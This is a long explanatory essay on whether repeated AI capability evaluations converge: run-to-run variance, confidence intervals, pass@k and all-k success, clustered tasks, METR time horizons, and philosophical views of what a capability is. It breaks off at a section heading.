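# Whether repeated AI evaluations converge on stable estimates of model capability

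## What an evaluation measures and what could converge

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system that yields a score or a finding. Developers, governments and independent researchers run evaluations to learn about capability, meaning what a system can do under stated conditions, though evaluators dispute the exact definition. Many of the best-known scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems. A benchmark might contain science questions with an answer key, or several hundred bug reports from real software projects with automatic checks on each repair.

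Running the same evaluation twice usually gives two slightly different scores, so evaluators test again, on the same tasks or on more of them, with other instructions, or on newer benchmarks. An estimate converges if it settles as this evidence comes in. A claim of convergence means little unless it specifies both the quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate, such as the average success rate over a defined kind of task, and the kind of evidence the evaluator is adding. Otherwise, two people can agree that a score "has converged" and mean different things.

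People rely on capability estimates when they release models, set safety thresholds and make forecasts, so it matters whether those estimates are stable. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that preliminary evaluations of its model Astra could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that further evaluations had put the model at that level and that it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen safeguards. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores; Lee (2026), for example, extends one trend to 2028 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations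 were only beginning to emerge.

### From a model to a score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks, shows how a score is produced. Each task is a real problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. A language model only produces text and cannot open files or run programs by itself, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold (also called a "harness"), software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The scaffold passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating this until the model submits a repair or reaches a limit. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

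A run is one attempt by a model at one task. The scoring rule turns each run into a number, here 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The score is the average over all 500 tasks. Other benchmarks give partial credit, or have a second language model grade the output against a written list of criteria.

Each link in this chain has settings. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, tells evaluators to record the prompt format, how much reasoning the model is allowed, whether its safeguards are on, and which company serves it. The company matters because two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities. A score therefore describes the model together with these settings, even when it is reported only as "Model X scores 60%."

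### Why one run differs from the next

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

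In practice, repeating a prompt often doesn't reproduce the same output, even without random sampling. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a result. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can swap them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the arithmetic may be perfectly repeatable for any given batch, and that the variation comes from which batch a request lands in. Customers of a hosted model can't control which batch that is.

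Small differences between an agent's runs grow because each step builds on the earlier ones, whereas one changed word in a short answer may have no effect. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by running the full benchmark ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. Runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the combinations, and scores still varied at temperature zero.

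An average can also hide how a model behaves on single tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because the evaluators expected its results to vary. The model's quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 0.94. Yet of the 32 test points behind the index, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer-use tasks five times and averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Nearly every task earned the same score on every attempt. Astra's average varied slightly more than GLM-5.1's, though on a different scoring scale, but its results on single tasks were far more consistent. Someone who needs one particular job done probably learns more from the consistency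 on single tasks than from the stability of the average.

### The score as an estimate

Readers mostly use the score on those 500 problem reports to judge how well a model would handle software problems outside the benchmark. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this inference explicit by treating a test's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The score then estimates the average score over that population, with some error because the test contains only part of it.

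Sampling error comes from seeing only some of the possible runs and tasks. It shrinks as evaluators independently sample more of them. Evaluators usually express it as a confidence interval. If the assumptions behind a 95% interval hold and an evaluator repeats the whole evaluation many times with newly sampled runs and tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals will contain the true value.

How wide the interval should be depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed questions of a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions happened to be included in the test. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions while the same data leave open which would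 do better on similar ones. Many published comparisons give no interval. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software tool for calculating them, says that the field has mostly reported scores as if they were exact. In its re-analysis of one public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

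Benchmark tasks are unlikely to be random draws, however, because builders choose them partly for whether a computer can grade them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading skews the choice of what to measure. Adding more tasks chosen the same way does not correct this bias.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy every time and its display also jitters by a hundred grams, averaging ten weighings will smooth out the jitter but not remove the two kilograms. That two-kilogram error is an example of bias, which is error that pushes the estimate one way however often the same procedure is repeated.

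Reliability is how far a measurement procedure gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far a score supports the claim that someone draws from it. A scale that is always off by the same two kilograms is highly reliable. Its readings support the claim "this person has gained a kilogram since March", because the error cancels, but not "this person weighs 80 kilograms". Even an accurate scale would provide little support for "this person is fit". Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the instrument, which is why *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) has evaluators state the claim before they judge the evidence for it.

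Benchmarks can have systematic errors that repetition doesn't remove. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, has errors in around 6.5% of its questions, so, as Lee points out, a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Running MMLU a thousand times would make the estimate more precise but leave that ceiling in place. Contamination, where test tasks or their solutions have reached a model's training data, usually raises the score instead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a language-model judge that prefers an answer because of its position on the page. The preference recurs in every repetition, so a reliability analysis cannot detect it and may count it as agreement.

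Vague concepts cause a similar problem earlier, when a test is designed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that key concepts were often poorly defined. If a test's builders have not decided what they mean by "reasoning", running the test more times will not resolve the ambiguity.

### Five things that might settle

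The easiest case is repeated runs of the same tasks with the same model and scaffold. Rankings sometimes settle before scores do. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up existing programs, scores over three rounds had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, yet the same agents came first, second and last each time. Whether rankings settle this quickly depends on how far apart the competitors are. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical variation among identical runs was larger than the spread between the six averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of comparisons.

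*New tasks of the same kind.* Fifty-two runs give a precise estimate of average performance on the flight-delay task, but they don't show how well the model would do on other tasks. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made a modest change to the data, scoring the finished programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained. Conversely, an evaluator who runs a model once on each of thousands of new tasks can get a stable average even if the outcome on many single tasks is nearly as unpredictable as a coin toss.

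*Prompts and scaffolds.* Bjarnason and colleagues tested the model Devstral-2 in two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of the tasks in one and 34.9% in the other, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5 points over ten rounds. Both scores were stable, but they differed by nearly 29 points. Repeating the test in only one scaffold would not have revealed this gap. To claim convergence across setups, an evaluator has to try many of them and decide beforehand whether the target is the average across reasonable setups or the best of them.

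*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) considers whether averaging scores across different benchmarks could cancel out their individual flaws. This relies on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent measurements approaches the true mean. Lee observes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, whereas much real work involves other people and shifting goals. A hundred benchmarks with that same slant could agree closely and still share an error, because their errors would not be independent. Raw scores are also hard to average, since 45% on a hard exam and 90% on an easy one have no common unit.

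Models and tests both change over the years, so a fixed score is the wrong thing to hope for. A scale on which old and new tests agree might hold steady, or a rate of improvement measured on that scale. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024, according to Lee, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and developers have largely stopped reporting the figure. The scores settled because of saturation. The best models solve nearly all of the benchmark, so it no longer separates them, even though the models kept improving. A model can also change while keeping the same name, because the company that hosts it may change the software behind it without notice.

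## Choosing the quantity to estimate

An evaluator who has run a model ten times on each of several hundred tasks can report the results in several ways. Average success is the share of all runs that passed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged the same way, is usually written pass^k, though "all-k success" is harder to confuse with pass@k. All three measures are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k and all-k success move apart and approach different limits.

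*τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that handle customer requests, introduced all-k success because an agent that changes airline bookings, for instance, has to follow the airline's rules with every customer. Pass@k suits work where a single success is enough, such as fixing code, since a programmer can ask for ten repairs, run the automatic tests and keep whichever one passes.

### Two test suites with the same average

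Imagine a model that solves every task in suite A half the time. In suite B it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Its average success is 50% on both. If the runs are independent, the other measures behave like this:

| Attempts (k) | A: at least once | A: every time | B: at least once | B: every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
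| 4 | 93.8% | 6.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 50% | 50% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If the model solves a given task with probability p, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is therefore 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over the tasks, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), and all-k success is the average of p^k. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving, and all-k success approaches the share it never fails. An evaluator can't work out either limit from the average of p. The formulas also assume independent runs, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that runs are often linked in practice.

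Real models fall between A and B. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks averaged 50%, its overall average would also be 50%, but as k grows, pass@k would rise towards two thirds and all-k success would fall towards one third.

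Those limits are rough, because METR runs each task six times and six runs can't show that a success rate is exactly 0 or 1. A model with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time. With more runs, the model would probably fail some of the "always" tasks and pass some of the "never" tasks.

An older result shows that the average success rate alone can be a poor guide to how often a model succeeds on every attempt. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight attempts, assuming independent runs. The gap suggests that GPT-4o solved a good share of the tasks almost every time. More recently, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at multi-stage data-analysis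 tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54.2% and all three times on 31.2%. On another group of 18, it never succeeded, so every measure was zero.

The standard way to estimate all-k success from n runs of a task is to take every possible set of k runs and calculate the share that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimate of all-eight success is 1/45, or 2.2%. The pass@8 estimate is 100%, because every set of eight runs includes at least one success.

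*AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which is too strong a claim. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time, if the runs are independent. With ten runs, the formula can return only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. It is unbiased but gives a very rough estimate for a single task.

### How far repeated attempts can go

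*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) set k as high as 10,000 attempts per problem, far more than most evaluators use. The models were weak by today's standards, but they solved many more problems when given more attempts. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Lite on one attempt and 56% within 250, at a time when the best single-attempt result was 43%. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the tiny model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000.

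Later work explained the shape of these curves. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it falls much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this to the many problems on which a model has a very small but nonzero chance of success. *More Bang for the Buck* shows that if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1), the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α) for large k. Halving the unsolved share then takes four times as many attempts when α is 0.5, and sixteen times as many when α is 0.25. The solved share can therefore look flat over any range of attempts an evaluator can practically run, even though it is still rising.

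Pass@k is informative only for a stated, finite number of attempts, k. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text a non-zero probability will solve every problem if it has unlimited attempts. Terrible and excellent models of this kind would therefore both score 100%.

A high pass@k is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer to 82.9% of MATH problems within 100 attempts and to 98.44% within 10,000. When Brown and colleagues had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Automatic tests can pick out successful attempts, but on 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems they could give different verdicts on the same repair. A test that wrongly passes a bad repair one time in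 fifty has little effect on a single attempt, but it will almost certainly pass at least one of 250 bad repairs. Dropping the SWE-bench Lite problems with unstable tests, however, left the results much the same.

### What counts as a capability

The choice of formula depends on what a capability is, and researchers disagree about that. On the simplest view, a capability is a success rate over a defined set of tasks. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, find this view built into ordinary benchmarks and trace it to classical test theory, developed in the early twentieth century for testing people. In that theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error that averages zero, so the average over repeated tests converges on the true score. As with Miller's larger population of questions, defining the population fixes the true value, and larger samples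 tend to give estimates closer to it. Jo and Wilson doubt that a model's errors are random in this way, since the model may do systematically better or worse with a benchmark's particular wording.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, accept that the average score on a fair sample of problems would converge, but deny that this average is a capability. They imagine measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat, by dipping in eight crude indicators such as a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. Five respond, so the tea's temperature is "62.5%". Hotter tea would score higher, but another set of indicators would give another number, and nobody could extend the scale beyond the range they had tried. They argue that a benchmark score of 62.5% has the same defects. This seems right for a mixed set of mathematics problems. It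 matters less to a company that samples test tasks from its customers' requests, because the company wants to know the success rate on that mix.

Others treat capability as a latent ability, an unobserved quantity estimated with a statistical model from a pattern of successes and failures. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts the hypothesis that AI systems have stable attributes of this kind. The philosopher Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, takes the same view of psychological tests. He says that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On the latent-ability view, capability has a true value before anyone runs a test.

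The evidence for one general ability is that scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes a single dimension underlying them, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon tracked Epoch's index closely until METR's tasks became too easy. But Epoch AI also suggests that companies may work separately on every domain before each release, which would make the scores rise together without a common ability. Adding more benchmarks would make the estimate of that dimension more stable under either explanation, so its stability can't be used to tell which is correct.

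Voudouris and colleagues object to item response theory, the usual family of statistical models, for a different reason. In most AI applications, a task counts as difficult only because other systems failed it. Adding stronger systems to the analysis can therefore shift every system's estimated ability, although no model has changed. They would rather treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass, which an engineer measures by finding the force at which it breaks. For arithmetic, an evaluator might vary the number of digits and chart how the success rate falls. The true value is then a curve, which repeated runs at each level of difficulty can approach.

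The difficulty is choosing the horizontal axis. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features make a problem hard for a language model. METR's time horizon is a partial attempt at such a curve, with demand measured by how long a task takes people. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length, which suggests that this measure leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

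### The best a model can do, and whether it tried

Someone assessing dangerous capabilities may care less about a model's typical performance than about what a determined user could get out of it. This suggests defining capability as the best performance that any feasible elicitation (through prompts, tools, training or more computing) can draw out. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think that most practitioners work with something close to this definition. In their version, a model can do something if there is some set of conditions under which it does so consistently. Failure on one prompt then doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, which fits the way evaluators treat failures.

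If capability means the best performance a model can reach with feasible effort, the true value is a maximum that depends on what counts as feasible. A week of prompt-writing and a month of further training would give different maxima. Sampling noise aside, the best result found so far can't fall as the search continues. If it stops rising, either the model has reached its maximum or the evaluators have run out of ideas, and repeating the same search won't show which.

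Harding and Sharadin think the definition also counts successes that don't show ability. Their example is a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He may have the skill but fail because the room is dark. He may also get every vase right without being able to detect forgeries, because he has memorised the labels or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. They therefore add a condition about trying, so that a model is able to do something if there are circumstances in which it consistently succeeds when it "tries". A model tries, in this sense, if the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which requires no inner will.

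Harding and Sharadin offer a test for whether a model is doing the task. Its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model would still output 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding. An evaluator using this test would put many questions to the model in several set-ups, discard the outputs that fail, and check whether the model succeeds consistently on the rest in at least one set-up.

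Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer, so with unlimited attempts it would get a perfect pass@k, but hardly anyone would say that it can do mathematics. The definition therefore has to require some consistency, though Harding and Sharadin let the required level vary with the capability. A single success may be enough to count a model as capable of producing hate speech.

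Within a single set-up, asking more questions brings the success rate among genuine attempts closer to a definite value. But if the model rarely tries, the evaluator discards most of the data and has little left to judge by. Nor can any finite number of failed set-ups rule out that a suitable one exists, although finding one where the model consistently succeeds would prove that it does. Harding and Sharadin themselves raise the hard case of a hypothetical model that training has made incapable of attempting hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

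### Measuring temperature before there were thermometers

All these views require that one can say what the true value is before asking whether testing reaches it. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes a case in which that order was impossible. Early thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers had set them to, but disagreed in between. Where mercury read 50 degrees, alcohol read 44 and water 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book. A thousand readings of the water thermometer could have given a very stable 26, but learning which liquid was right would have required the real temperature, and so a thermometer already known to be correct.

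Chang argues that people refined the concept of temperature and the instruments for measuring it together, a process he calls epistemic iteration. They began with bodily sensations of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids generally expand as they feel hotter, built devices that could rank things by heat, and then trusted the devices over their sensations where the two conflicted. Caves, for instance, feel warmer in winter but are actually warmer in summer. Numbered scales came later and allowed more precise theories, which supported better scales. At each stage people corrected the one before, without any outside standard to check against. Chang concludes that this kind of progress can't mean getting closer to the truth.

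If capability is like temperature in this respect, it has no true value before evaluators define the quantity. Repeated testing can settle the value under their current definition. If two tests keep disagreeing, that may be a reason to redefine the quantity instead of averaging the results.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, using the jostling of small grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured it using the electric charge on oil drops. Their methods relied on different assumptions but gave closely similar values. Isaac argues that such precise agreement depends partly on the world itself, and so is evidence of something real and stable, even if nobody knew the true value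 beforehand.

Agreement among capability benchmarks is so far weaker evidence than Perrin's and Millikan's, because most benchmarks have similar tasks and grading. *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, draws on Chang's book and takes a view close to Isaac's, that agreement between differently designed measures suggests a single underlying property. It also gives a reason to expect a difficulty with AI that doesn't arise with temperature. If one model is better at Python and another at translating Latin, which is more capable depends on how much weight each task gets.

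Some concepts may not fit on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives poverty and the quality of PhD programmes as examples of concepts with so many aspects that a single number loses part of their meaning. If general capability is also such a concept, a combined score can still converge, but its value will depend partly on the weights its designers chose.

### Fifty per cent or ninety-nine

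The choice of quantity became a subject of public debate in May 2026, when METR published a time horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The result was around the top of the range that METR's tasks could measure, and some commentators concluded that the model had broken the scale. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, answered that this was true only at a 50% success standard, which he considers arbitrary and low. The same tasks left plenty of room to measure improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. Marcus regards inconsistent performance as the central problem with generative AI, and a graph based on 50% success doesn't address it.

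The required success rate changes the estimated time horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at a similar pace. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It has not reported a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time with human experts.

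METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. If that curve runs on the logarithm of task length and reaches 80% at a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches 99% at roughly one two-hundredth. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a 99% horizon of under five minutes. But that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that real measurement would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Even then, a model with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three tasks in each range, so a few faulty tasks could change the result. If one task in fifty were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

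The same note calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought", included mainly as a check. The 80% and 50% figures come from the same simple curve, which weakens METR's case for expecting similar trends at higher success rates. Marcus is therefore right that the 50% results leave performance at 95% or 99% largely unknown, but they don't show that it is poor. A 99% success rate is also not a natural benchmark for human ability. A contributor to the forum discussion *Improved visualizations of METR Time Horizons paper* notes that human experts might fall below 90%, or even 80%, on some of the same tasks.

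How much the 50% standard misleads users depends on whether they can tell which tasks the model reliably solves, or can check its output. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon, so its success rate of about half did not mean an even chance on each task. A user who could identify that third could have depended on GPT-5 for those tasks, but one who could neither identify them nor check the output would have been relying on a tool that failed about half the time.

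An evaluator who needs a 99% figure also can't get it by running a small set of tasks more often. In *George Adams's Shortform*, a forum thread, a commenter writing as one of METR's staff considers running each of METR's 40 one-minute tasks 25 times. A good model would probably pass all 1,000 runs, because none of the 40 tasks happened to contain anything it fails at. A thousand different tasks might well include one that did.

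## Repeating runs and adding tasks

Running 40 tasks 25 times each produces as many results as running 1,000 tasks once, but it usually leaves a larger sampling error. Miller shows why in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Suppose a model succeeds on task i with probability p_i. A single run scores 1 or 0, which is p_i plus a random error that averages zero. The variance of that error (its standard deviation squared) is p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging K independent runs divides it by K. Success rates also differ from task to task, so the score depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. These two variances add up, and averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides their sum by n:

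variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average run variance ÷ K) ÷ n

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the true average. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

In Miller's worked example, success rates range evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average run variance is 1/6. For a test of 200 tasks, and one of 800, this gives the following standard errors in percentage points:

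| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Error in the score for these tasks | Error in the score for this kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 16 | 3,200 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Repeating runs on the same tasks makes the estimate converge on the model's score for those tasks, but only adding new tasks brings it closer to the model's score for that kind of task in general. With 200 tasks, the error in the last column never falls below 2.0 points, however many runs are added, while running 800 different tasks once each reduces it to 1.8.

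How much repetition helps depends on where the variance comes from. If a model solves every task half the time, as in suite A of the previous section, all the variance comes from the runs and repetition can remove it. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, as in suite B, repetition removes none of the variance. A single pass through 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points in both cases.

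Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require reasoning, calculation or tools. The model scored 22.7% over these 3,392 runs, but the 95% interval still ran from 14.0% to 31.4%. A formula in the same paper that treats every run as independent would have given an interval of only 1.4 points on either side. Miller warns against pooling runs this way because repeated answers to one question are not independent draws from the population of questions.

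For a fixed total number of runs, the best plan is to use as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if the variance between tasks is five times the run variance, 100 tasks with four runs each have a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. But this comparison counts only the cost of running the model, not the cost of building tasks. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a contract-reading benchmark of 510 documents that cost an estimated $2 million to build because law students and experienced attorneys had to label the text. Evaluators often repeat runs because they have no more tasks.

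Sometimes the tasks in the test are the only ones that matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives as examples a driving-theory test with published questions and an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample of one. In these cases, the run variance is the only sampling error, and the usual formula overstates the uncertainty. NIST found that the usual intervals for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were much too wide for the score on those particular questions, though valid for the wider population of questions.

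### Why not lower the temperature?

Random choices between tokens cause much of the run variance. Miller advises against removing this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

If a model's success rates on a true-or-false test again range evenly from 0 to 1, then at temperature zero it always gets a question right if it previously did so more than half the time, and always gets it wrong otherwise. The run variance disappears, but the variance between tasks triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. On 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points, the same as for one run at the original temperature, but repeating runs can no longer reduce it. The average can also change. It rises from 67% to 75% if the success rates range evenly from one third to 1.

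Sampling temperature can change both the main source of noise in a score and the score itself. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding computer code, Wang found that at a temperature of 0.8 most of the noise came from variation between runs, while at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions. The total noise stayed about the same. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the programming model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold. For Devstral-2, the change was too small to distinguish from noise.

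When a model answers multiple-choice questions in its first token, without writing out any reasoning, the evaluator can do better by using the probability the model gives to the correct answer as the score. This removes the run variance without changing the model's behaviour.

### Tasks that come in groups

Miller's formula assumes that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. MGSM contains the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages.

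Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, correct for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. The confidence interval widens if a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP and 1.88 times on MGSM, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test like DROP. Because variance is the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones would.

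In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on one small mathematics model by drawing many samples from GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was about as wide as in the first, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

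Survey statisticians predict this effect by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same group. Qiu's ρ was 0.74, so ten variants per template should multiply the variance by 7.7 and the standard error by 2.8. The actual ratio of standard errors was about 3.5. It was higher because the sample of 100 templates used up much of a limited pool, which made that sample less variable than the formula assumes.

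Grouping matters less for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Across 129 public submissions, the project typically accounted for only about 3% of the variance in outcomes. But 40 tasks from two projects still gave only as much precision as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Clustered methods also become unreliable with so few groups. Qiu built 95% intervals by resampling whole projects. These contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because one project gives no information about how much projects differ.

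Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Widening the ordinary intervals accordingly brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% in the concentrated samples, but for pass@16 coverage fell as low as 76%.

### Comparing two models

Two models tend to do badly on the same tasks. In a paired comparison, an evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task, which cancels much of the shared difficulty, and then calculates the standard error of those differences. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, so the comparison is more precise when the models' results are more strongly correlated across tasks.

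Wang measured the gain using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their results as separate samples. Either pairing the results or averaging many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. After pairing, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs, which repetition can remove. Repeated runs are therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how well either would do on new tasks.

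Repeated runs can't show whether a difference between two models would hold on other tasks. Wang gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, another answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. An error bar based on the spread between runs would be zero, yet another hundred questions could easily reverse the order. Wang criticises the published error bars of Terminal-Bench, a well-known agent benchmark, for including only variation between runs.

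Wang also found a rule of thumb for readers who have only the headline scores. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two similar models' scores is about the same as the standard error of either score. On 500 tasks with scores near 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points isn't statistically significant.

### A perfect score on thirty tasks

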